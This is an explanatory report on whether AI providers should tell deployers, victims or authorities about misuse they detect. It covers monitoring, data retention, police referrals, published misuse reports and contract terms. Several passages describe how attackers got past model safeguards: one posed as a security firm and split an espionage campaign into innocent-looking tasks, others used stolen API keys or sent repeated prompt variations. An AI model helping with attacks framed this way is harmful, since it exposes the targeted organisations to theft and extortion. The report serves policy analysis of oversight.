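# Should AI providers have a duty to tell deployers, victims or authorities about misuse they observe?

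## What a model provider can see, and whom it could tell

An AI provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that runs an AI model and lets other people use it. Some people use the model in the provider's own chat app. Others reach it through a deployer, a business or public body that has built the model into its own product or work. Each request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can notice some attempts to use its model for harm, such as fraud, hacking or planning violence. It can also notice things that nobody meant to show it, such as a password in a pasted document. Providers already refuse many harmful requests and close accounts. Whether they should also have to tell someone depends partly on what they can know.

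### One request and the parties to it

Suppose an accounting-software company has built a writing assistant into its product. A subscriber asks the assistant for an email in a large bank's name telling customers to confirm their passwords. The app sends the request to the company's server, which adds the company's standing instructions for the model, any earlier messages, and a secret key that identifies the company's account. The server then sends everything to the model's provider through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The provider checks the key, runs the model and sends back an answer or a refusal.

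The provider now has the text, the reply, the time and an account, but the account belongs to the software company that deployed the model, so the provider does not know who the subscriber is. The deployer has the subscriber's name, email address and payment record. It may also know that the subscriber runs anti-fraud training for banks, in which case the email is harmless. The bank does not know about the email and will probably hear of it only if somebody sends it. It may not be a customer of either company.

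Providers let deployers send information that helps distinguish the individual users behind an account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, a safety identifier, which is a scrambled code for each end user. Anthropic also lets deployers choose whether to pass on user codes, and Microsoft can list potentially abusive users only if its customers send user information. The deployer keeps the user's name, login and credit card details. In a consumer app such as ChatGPT, the provider is also the deployer, so it holds both the account and the conversation, and there is no separate business to tell.

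### How misuse comes to light

The idea that a company selling AI over an API should watch for misuse predates the current chatbots. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) first set it out in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, for services such as face recognition and translation. They pointed out that providers already count requests for billing, and could also record the inputs, the outputs and any data their systems generate in between. For face recognition, they proposed several warning signs. A high rate of requests, or many faces in one image, might mean surveillance of a population. Repeated searches for one face might mean that somebody is tracking a person, and repeated detection of placards might mean that somebody is screening protests. Where a provider could not foresee the form of misuse, it could compare a customer's traffic with that customer's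 past traffic or with other customers' traffic, much as security teams look for intruders on a network.

Javadi and colleagues warned that such patterns would often be "only indicative" of misuse. They were looking for misuse by the deployer itself, and their scheme ended with the provider looking into the case. They did not discuss whether the provider should then tell a victim or the police.

Monitoring today follows the same outline with far better tools. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, models that label text by type of harm during a conversation. A classifier can trigger extra instructions to the main model or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. To detect misuse that shows only across many interactions, such as an automated influence operation, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account.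 According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators also use leads from intelligence partners and open sources.

Microsoft describes how it detects abuse of the OpenAI models it hosts. Classifiers grade prompts and answers by type and severity of harm. A second system scores the customer's pattern of use, giving more weight to frequent or severe content and to signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Another AI model may then check a sample of the flagged material, and an employee may review it if the automated result is too uncertain. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft lets some customers with confidential data opt out of human review, but acknowledges that detection may then be less accurate.

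Much of this depends on keeping records. Anthropic gives the reason in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*: some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works, and an espionage or extortion campaign may look innocent one request at a time. Retention periods are short and they vary:

- OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default.
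- Google keeps prompts and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page.
- Anthropic, as it explains in *API and data retention*, does not keep API conversations by default, except for 30 days with its most capable models. It may keep flagged material for up to two years.

A provider that wanted to warn the bank in the example would therefore usually have weeks to do so. If the bank asked six months later, the text would probably be gone unless a system had flagged it at the time.

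### What escapes monitoring

Under zero data retention, an arrangement open to approved business customers, the provider does not store prompts and answers once it has replied. Classifiers can still check each request as it comes in, but the provider cannot go back and review the traffic later. The arrangement has exceptions. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

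Both OpenAI and Anthropic have been building a middle way since the summer of 2026. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing automatically looks for patterns across related requests. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026, in which flags go straight to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to review them. These systems automatically alert the deployer, but they leave the provider with little to tell anyone else, because an alert's category and severity do not identify the victim.

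Many businesses use a model through a large cloud company and don't deal directly with the firm that trained it, so the cloud company may see misuse that the model's maker cannot. On Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS stores and may review flagged traffic from Anthropic's Fable 5 and does not share it with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Microsoft states that prompts to the OpenAI models it hosts are not available to OpenAI, but for Claude on Microsoft's platform, Anthropic itself processes the data. Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring rules require customers of Fable 5 to share retained data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data retained on Google's Agent Platform stays with Google.

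These arrangements also change quickly. InfoQ (2026) reported that Bedrock customers complained in June, when Fable 5 launched with data sharing that some holders of health records feared they could not legally accept. AWS no longer shares that traffic with the model's developer. A rule addressed to "the developer" would therefore bind a company that cannot see the requests. The duty would have to fall on whoever runs the model and can see them, which on Bedrock is AWS.

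No provider can see how people use a model they have downloaded and run themselves. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, without an account or any log held by someone else. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put these open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025. The 2026 edition found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. A reporting duty on providers would not cover this use, so a careful criminal has a reason to switch to open-weight models.

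### What there is to tell, and to whom

A provider does see three kinds of problem. The first is abuse, meaning use of the model to do harm. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described cyberattacks, state surveillance and influence campaigns that it had shut down, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The second is leaked sensitive data, meaning a password, customer file or medical record that turns up in a request where it does not belong. The person who sent it may be a thief or merely careless. The third is requests that suggest a danger to the sender or someone else, even though the sender may not be using the model to do harm.

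A provider could report each kind to the deployer, to the organisation or person at risk, or to an authority. OpenAI (2025) tells parents that it may notify them when its systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager's conversations. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for child abuse reports, in the second half of 2025. In the table, the cells that name a company describe existing or announced practice, and the rest are invented.

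| | Deployer | Affected organisation or person | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abuse** | Microsoft emails a customer after confirming abuse in its traffic | A provider warns a bank that someone is writing fake emails in its name | Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to NCMEC |
| **Leaked sensitive data** | Anthropic sends a business customer signs that someone has stolen its credentials | A provider tells a hospital that its patient records have appeared in a stranger's request | A provider tells the police about a file of stolen card numbers |
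| **Requests that suggest danger** | A provider tells a school that a pupil has described an attack in its tutoring app | OpenAI may notify parents of a teenager's possible self-harm | A provider gives the police a user's threat to kill a named person |

The consequences of a report depend on what the provider saw and whom it tells. A leaked password can usually be traced to its owner, who can change it in minutes with little inconvenience even if the alarm was false. Reporting a threat to kill involves predicting what a person will do, and a mistaken report can bring the police to an innocent user's door. Telling the deployer keeps the matter between two companies that already have a contract, whereas warning the bank reveals something about one company's customer to an outsider.

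### What "duty" can mean

A moral duty to warn arises when the provider knows of a danger that others do not know about and a warning might prevent harm. This duty can exist where no statute requires a warning, but no court will enforce it.

A contractual duty normally protects only the parties to the contract. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's policy for its most capable models, refers to a promise to notify customers if somebody breaches the data Anthropic retains. That promise covers a failure of Anthropic's own security. It does not cover a customer's misuse of the model against a third party, and the bank in the example has no contract to rely on. Contracts can also place responsibility on customers. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' conduct and for any reporting the law requires of them.

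A legal duty to report applies regardless of what the contract says. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI says the law requires frontier model providers to report. Company documents can obscure this duty. AWS, for example, writes only that it "may" file such a report.

A duty to report misuse could apply only once the provider knows of it, without requiring the provider to look for it. Javadi and colleagues discussed a rule of this type in the European Union's E-Commerce Directive, which protected hosting companies from liability for illegal material until they had actual knowledge of it and then required them to remove it promptly. They were unsure whether AI services qualified for that protection, and they saw that such a rule could tempt a provider to "play dumb". Requiring providers to look for misuse would prevent this, but they would then have to monitor everyone's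 requests.

Most of the policies providers have published so far allow them to disclose misuse but don't require it. Google "may" contact a developer whose use breaks its rules. Anthropic shares findings with governments and partners "when relevant". *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examined major American AI companies' public documents on referrals to law enforcement. No company disclosed which specific facts decide a referral, and none disclosed a requirement that the target be identifiable or a practice of telling the user afterwards. Even companies with narrow criteria had kept broader powers to share. Under such policies, a provider could report the person who wrote the fake bank email or keep quiet, and neither that person nor the bank could predict which.

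## What providers do now when they find misuse

A provider that finds misuse usually deals only with the account behind it and tells nobody else. Sometimes it also sends a notification telling a deployer, a victim or a person at risk what it saw. It may also make a referral, passing information about a user to the police on its own initiative. Providers have published a fair amount about how they catch and ban users, but much less about when they tell anyone else.

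### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens when a ChatGPT conversation suggests violence. Automated tools, including classifiers and blocklists, scan what users write and how they behave. If a tool flags a conversation, trained staff read it along with the surrounding messages and look at any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI considers human review important because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it.

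The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. If the breach warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. A limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against "structured criteria" that OpenAI does not list. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

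Microsoft is gentler with business customers, usually letting them explain or fix the problem. A practical reason for the difference is that closing a deployer's account could cut off thousands of innocent end users, whereas a ChatGPT account normally belongs to one person.

### Which steps are promised

How firmly a company commits itself depends on whom it would be telling.

| Who hears | What providers have published | How firm it is |
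|---|---|---|
| The user | OpenAI aims to revoke access after a bannable offence and reviews appeals | Stated practice |
| The deployer | Microsoft emails the customer after confirming abuse; Google "may" contact the developer | Stated practice at Microsoft, discretionary at Google |
| Organisations at risk | Anthropic describes notices in particular cases | Discretionary |
| Parents of teenagers | OpenAI may notify them of possible acute distress | Discretionary |
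| Police | OpenAI notifies them of an "imminent and credible" risk to others; Anthropic "may" share data to prevent serious harm | A stated rule at OpenAI, which judges the risk itself; discretionary at Anthropic |
| NCMEC | Providers report child sexual abuse material | Required by US law |

Chinese companies have a broader legal duty. In a late 2025 comparison of eight AI companies' reporting practices, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, noted that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to remove unlawful content and to report both the incident and any misuse by users to the authorities. The institute described this as a system for policing information, with no direct link to catastrophic risks. Reports to the state do not obviously help a bank or hospital that a criminal is about to attack.

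Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's AI Code of Practice must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The report must cover the harm, the people affected and the model's role. Because the commitment deals with harm that has already happened, it would not require a provider to report a threat or an unfinished fraud.

### The published misuse reports

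Several providers publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. The most recent large one is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a 154-page report published in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. The report covers seven kinds of harm from December 2025 to August 2026: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and attempts to copy a model's abilities into another model.

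Providers' public reports of misuse are often detailed. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. It also describes a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which attracted little attention. Anthropic also publishes technical traces, such as internet addresses and domains the attackers used. Any security team can search its own records for these traces, so publishing them can warn victims whom Anthropic has not identified.

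In other cases, misuse is harder to identify. ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) describes one in which Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus. A provider that wanted to report the request would have to choose between the applicant's university, the funder and a government, and might be accusing an honest scientist.

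OpenAI has published more often. The Future of Life Institute lists eight OpenAI reports between February 2024 and October 2025. They name groups such as the influence networks Storm-2035 and Spamouflage, give the number of accounts banned, and describe tactics ranging from phishing to election interference. The institute also lists a January 2025 Google report on how scammers and state-aligned groups tried to use Gemini for deception, persuasion and hacking. It did not assess Microsoft, whose published abuse process covers telling the customer. The institute mentions no warnings to victims in its summaries of the OpenAI and Google reports, but this is weak evidence either way because it was cataloguing safety practices in general.

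Anthropic addresses the question mostly with a general statement that, in each case, it stopped the activity and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The statement doesn't mention victims. Anthropic does say it engaged victims, along with authorities and partners, in its account of criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Another case involved a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations and took students' personal data from an education company. The measures Anthropic lists there include bans and extra monitoring but not contact with victims, so readers can't tell whether it warned the education company.

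Anthropic explained the report by writing that it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". It accepts a duty there to tell the public about misuse after it happens, without naming most victims. It chose the cases because they were notable and new, and warned that they are not typical, so their number doesn't show how much misuse it finds.

### One case from start to finish

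The case that drew the most attention was an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Fortune (2025), the attackers posed as a legitimate cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences and split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks without giving Claude the full context. With little human supervision, Claude inspected the targets' systems, identified the most valuable databases, wrote code to break in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

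During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic worked out the scope of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. There was no innocent deployer to tell, because the attackers held the accounts themselves.

Anthropic did not name the organisations or the authorities, or say what day the notices went out or whether organisations that had fought off the attack received one. The timing matters because attacks can be fast. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attacker went from first access to bulk theft at a software company in only hours. In another, the attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A warning that arrives after ten days can still help a victim change its passwords and prepare for extortion, but it cannot prevent such a theft.

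It is also hard to say who counts as a victim. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and used it to extract data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. At an airline, the attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic writes that it engaged "victims", which could mean only the software provider or also the provider's customers. The airline is better placed than Anthropic to tell the passengers.

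The same report describes attackers who stole the keys that companies use to reach AI models and used them to run their own attacks, in one case for about three weeks. A hacktivist campaign against European political parties ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The provider sees this traffic under the name of a legitimate customer, so if it automatically reported the account holder without investigating, it would give the police the name of a victim.

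### When OpenAI tells the police, parents or a trusted contact

OpenAI used to refer users to the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, recalls that the company came under pressure to loosen this test after the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, because its staff had known about the attacker's conversations months earlier. Later that month, OpenAI said that under changes it had already made, it would have referred those messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It also promised the Canadian government further steps.

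Under the newer test, set out in the April statement, OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to ...". OpenAI calls its criteria flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means or timing in a chat. Specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases.

OpenAI's standard still uses the words "imminent" and "credible", but less evidence can now satisfy it. A reviewer may find a risk imminent even if the user has given no date, and credible even if the user has named nobody. This should catch some people whom a stricter checklist would miss, since few attackers write out a full plan, but it makes the rule harder to predict and check. The April wording also drops "serious physical" before "harm", and OpenAI does not explain whether it meant to widen the test. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's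 claim about the Tumbler Ridge messages because they have neither the detailed criteria nor the full conversations.

When the danger is to the user, OpenAI may alert people close to them. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's, though they cannot read the conversations. OpenAI alerts parents to possible signs of acute distress only in rare cases, by email, text message or push notification, and shares only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. In April, the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support.

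These notices require much less evidence than a police referral. "Possible signs" of distress are enough, and the harm need not be imminent. This lower threshold is easier to defend because somebody has agreed to the notices in advance, and a false alarm normally leads to an awkward conversation at home, though not in every family. If a teenager is distressed about a violent parent, the notice may go to that parent.

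### Anthropic's referrals

News organisations have reported three occasions in the second half of 2026 when Anthropic told law enforcement about a user's threat. Two of the threats were against Anthropic.

The earliest case was in San Francisco. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, summarises reporting by The San Francisco Standard, a local news site that obtained the police report. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. An Anthropic spokesperson called the episode "our safeguards process working as intended". The man told the Standard that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

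The journalist Daniel Boguslaw reports in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic did not show the police the messages, citing internal policy. He objects that the company reported a man for his words and then withheld the evidence. Withholding the messages protects some of the user's privacy, and the police can still seek a court order. But until they get one, they have to decide how to approach an apparently armed man based on a company's summary.

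At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that she had got a new gun. Constantin (2026), drawing on the arrest report, writes in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's monitoring flagged the statements and that a human team reviewed them because they were so severe, then reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home. According to the sheriff, she later told them that she used AI like a "diary".

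Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* that court records list a felony count filed on 30 September under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. By Downing's count, this was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August.

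The latest referral involved authorities in two countries. According to Kim (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, a man in his forties near Seoul, annoyed by Claude's answers, wrote on 24 November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives as freight. Anthropic sent the message and his user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police, who traced him through his internet address. Officers came to his home on 2 December while a tactical unit stood by. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that they found no explosives or other hazardous materials and closed the case. He told them he had been angry and meant the message as a joke.

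Eight days passed between the message and the visit. Kim reports that Anthropic passed the message on at once, so most of the delay probably arose between the two countries' police forces. Even so, a referral that took eight days to lead to a visit would not have stopped an imminent attack.

Anthropic has published no threshold for these decisions beyond two general passages. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September, allows it to share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" (quoted in Constantin). On a support page about government requests, Anthropic makes a stricter promise to disclose user information only through valid legal process, except in an emergency that "may result in imminent physical harm or death" (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation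 With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*).

The two passages could lead to different results. For example, the privacy policy would cover a threat to burn down an empty warehouse next month, but the emergency exception would not. Dellinger assumed that the Florida case had met the emergency test, which is plausible given the new gun. But the page containing that test is about answering government requests, and nobody had made one in Florida. The privacy policy fits a voluntary referral better, and it does not require the harm to be imminent. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not explained who decides, how fast, by what standard, or what happens to conversations that don't meet it. He does not argue that the company should have kept quiet in San Francisco or Florida.

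The two threats against Anthropic raise a further difficulty, because the company was the observer, the judge of the danger and the possible victim. It has good reason to be careful. Days after the San Francisco messages, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", which Boguslaw sees as a system for watching activists who oppose AI. The three known referrals do not support that view, since each began with an explicit threat of violence. But they do not show whether Anthropic would act as readily on an equally vague threat against a stranger.

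### Sharing between companies

A ban by one provider achieves little if the user can open an account with another. Attackers already combine models. The hacktivist who targeted European parties had software that checked findings from several AI models, and another criminal stole a vendor's keys to several providers' models. Providers also get leads from outside the industry. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group.

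The main formal channel runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Future of Life Institute summarises:

- flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security
- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them
- model capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale

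The agreement is deliberately limited to national security and public safety, and its examples include biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It probably does not cover someone who writes fake bank emails or threatens a neighbour. The institute could not establish how members use the agreement, and it found no public sign that xAI, the developer of Grok, systematically shares such information with other companies.

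The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share intelligence about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure. The centre could inform a power company that has no contract with any AI provider, but it would do less for a private individual whom a user has threatened.

### What outsiders cannot learn

The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. It did find promises to inform governments, but these are triggered by a model's capabilities rather than a user's conduct. Anthropic, for example, promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level.

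Anthropic publishes figures on banned accounts, appeals, reports to NCMEC and requests from law enforcement. The institute's list of those figures doesn't include how many referrals Anthropic makes unprompted or how many organisations it warns. The public knows about the cases in San Francisco, Florida and South Korea because police or reporters disclosed them. There are probably more, since Anthropic now routinely reports threats to police departments across the United States, according to Boguslaw, although some of those threats may have reached Anthropic through routes other than Claude.

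Providers occasionally let outside experts review their reports before publication. The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, had done this for Anthropic's September report and called its biological cases "chilling". But Anthropic had selected those cases, so no one can tell from them how often its judgement was wrong.

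The known referrals also don't establish an error rate. The South Korean police found no danger. The man in San Francisco had not been charged when the Standard published its report. In Florida, prosecutors can prove that the woman wrote the messages without proving that she would have fired a shot. Three cases are also too few to calculate a rate, and they leave out every conversation that a reviewer read and decided not to report.

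## The case for telling the deployer

Telling the deployer is the mildest step a provider can take short of keeping quiet, because the deployer usually has the same conversation in its own records and the police need not be involved. A duty to tell the deployer is also practical, because the deployer can identify the user and act on that user alone.

Suppose a bank has built a customer-service assistant on a provider's model. One customer asks it to write a text message in the bank's style, warning people that their accounts are at risk and that they should move their money to a "safe" account, which is actually his. Over a week he sends forty such requests. He also asks for versions aimed at older people, and asks what size of incoming payment would make the bank suspicious. The provider's classifiers flag the requests, and a reviewer concludes that someone is running a fraud.

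### What the deployer knows and can do

The bank can see every payment the customer has received. If it sends the provider safety identifiers, it can also trace the flagged identifier back to him. It made the identifier by running his customer number through a function that always gives the same output for the same input. To find a match, it can run its customer list through the function again, which the provider cannot do without the list.

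The bank also knows the context. AWS says on its public-sector blog that the safety mechanisms built into models "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need". Its examples of legitimate need include police analysts who review threats and healthcare providers who process notes about patients in crisis. If the forty requests had an innocent explanation, such as staff training, the bank could find out with a phone call.

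A provider that cannot single out one user must either tolerate the misuse or punish everybody. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, asked for help after Microsoft's Azure cloud blocked all requests from a platform whose users include medical students. The error message mentioned only "behavior that may violate our content policy". Alvarez guessed that the students had uploaded study material with explicit medical terms, and wanted Azure to refuse only that request. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) describes a similar case in April, when Anthropic cut off a company called Belo and sent an email that did not explain which rule Belo had supposedly broken. About 60 employees lost access for 15 hours, apparently because of a false positive.

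The deployer also bears much of the responsibility for misuse. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. If a third party sues Anthropic because a customer's user broke the usage policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay the judgment, unless the claim arises from Anthropic's own wrongdoing. The contract's cap on most liability, set at a year's fees, does not apply to this obligation. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* likewise makes developers responsible for ensuring that their users obey the law. Under terms like these, the bank could end up paying for a fraud it didn't know about, even though the provider had noticed it.

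A provider could answer that the deployer also has the conversations and should check them itself, and OpenAI offers developers a free moderation tool for doing so. This is reasonable to expect of a large bank with its own fraud team, but less so of a company of three people. If somebody steals the deployer's API key, the deployer cannot check the conversations, because the thief sends requests straight to the provider and the deployer has no record of them.

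alabunskiy, in *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, describes being in this position. OpenAI closed the account of a company that used it for three small demonstrations on its website. The company suspected that someone had stolen a key and asked what OpenAI had detected, so that it could fix the problem. It received a standard reply with no explanation. This is only the company's side of the story, but if it is right about the key, OpenAI had the only evidence of the theft and did not share it with the victim.

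The contracts are one-sided about reporting compromised accounts. Customers must promptly tell Anthropic if they believe someone has compromised their account, and must promptly tell OpenAI if they learn of unauthorised access. Anthropic's terms contain no matching promise to customers, although the company describes sending business customers signs of stolen credentials.

### What safety identifiers already make possible

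OpenAI has the most detailed published system for dealing with individual end users, which relies on safety identifiers. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

If the deployer sends an identifier for each user, OpenAI can act against one person. It may first delay that user's answers while it runs more checks. After a "high confidence" violation it blocks the identifier completely, and it currently has no way to unblock one. The deployer needs to know about the block because it must stop the person from opening a new account with a new identifier, and must help the customer if OpenAI has made a mistake. OpenAI lets deployers route warnings and deactivation notices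 about a single identifier to their own investigators. It also warns that repeated violations can still lead to the whole organisation losing access.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar arrangement for suspected hacking. If OpenAI has identifiers for individual users, it may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access to the model.

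OpenAI also promises "more actionable feedback" about violations to deployers that send identifiers, but it does not define the phrase, which could mean a list of the requests concerned or just a category of harm. In *Clearer Warning Messages*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the company bans organisations for obscure reasons when it could have reported its concerns about the particular user. Identifiers let OpenAI make such reports, but its promise does not commit it to doing so.

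The bank's problem, fraud, is also not among the grounds OpenAI currently names for blocking an identifier. Those are suspicious activity in biology or chemistry and, under the cybersecurity checks, hacking. The bank would therefore have to rely on OpenAI's general warnings about breaches of its rules. OpenAI says these warnings give the reason, next steps and a link for appeals.

Anthropic's system is less developed. According to Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, user codes let the company "more precisely pinpoint violations". Anthropic advises deployers to store an identifier with each request so they can find the offending text later, and to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. But Anthropic's warnings to API customers depend on the level of violations across the entire account, so they don't help a deployer find the user it is supposed to suspend.

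### How the providers' notices compare

| Service | Whom the provider tells, and when | Detail | Chance to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The organisation, by email, after repeated high-risk requests | A reason and next steps; some notices concern a single identifier | Appeal link in the email |
| Anthropic | The API customer, when violations across its account pass a threshold | No minimum stated | Email to contest a warning |
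| Microsoft Azure | The customer, by email, after Microsoft confirms abuse | Microsoft's finding | Usually a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases |
| Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | The account's email address, if AWS chooses to ask about the customer's use | AWS's questions | A reply; silence may lead to suspension |
| Google Cloud | The customer, if staff choose to ask for clarification | Google's questions | A reply; failure to fix the problem may lead to suspension |

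Microsoft comes closest to promising to tell the deployer. AWS and Google describe asking the customer for an explanation when they need one. None of the five providers commits to a deadline for telling the deployer after discovering misuse. OpenAI's seven days run from the warning to the cut-off, so they don't limit how long it may wait before sending the warning.

Anthropic's contract gives deployers a weaker right to an explanation for a suspension than for a termination over a serious breach, even though a suspension can stop their product working immediately. To end the agreement over a serious breach, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice "detailing the nature of the breach". To suspend a deployer, it need only make "reasonable efforts" to give written notice, with no required content. It also accepts no liability for the deployer's losses from a suspension.

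Cloud companies are more forthcoming about ordinary security problems. Google Cloud writes that "we notify affected customers", without a "may", when it becomes aware of abuse such as phishing or a leaked key. An alert about leaked credentials names the account they belong to, and the customer can appeal after fixing the problem. Google Cloud now also sends these notices as structured logs that a customer's security software can read, because emails were hard to process automatically.

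A comparable channel already exists for AI, though for a different problem. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes checks on whether an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a user's behalf, has misread its instructions and might, for example, delete data or send it to the wrong place. If the monitor finds a possible error, OpenAI's system can automatically alert the deployer's server. The deployer then downloads the details, which include the time, the model, one of four categories of concern, and reference numbers for the request and the answer, according to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*. With those numbers, the deployer can find the conversation in its own records, so OpenAI does not have to send a transcript.

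OpenAI sends the alerts even under zero data retention, but leaves out the description of the problem. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains how an organisation can collect them centrally for both the API and ChatGPT workspaces. The alerts cover the agent's mistakes and don't accuse the user, but a notice about the fraudster would need almost the same fields, plus his safety identifier. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that specific notices are technically impossible. Microsoft also has the reference such a notice would need, since its reviewers look up flagged prompts by request number.

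### The gap in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies along the supply chain to inform each other, but mostly requires deployers to inform providers. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk AI system must monitor how it works. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents, to the provider first.

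Article 20 covers information going the other way. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate and tell the authorities.

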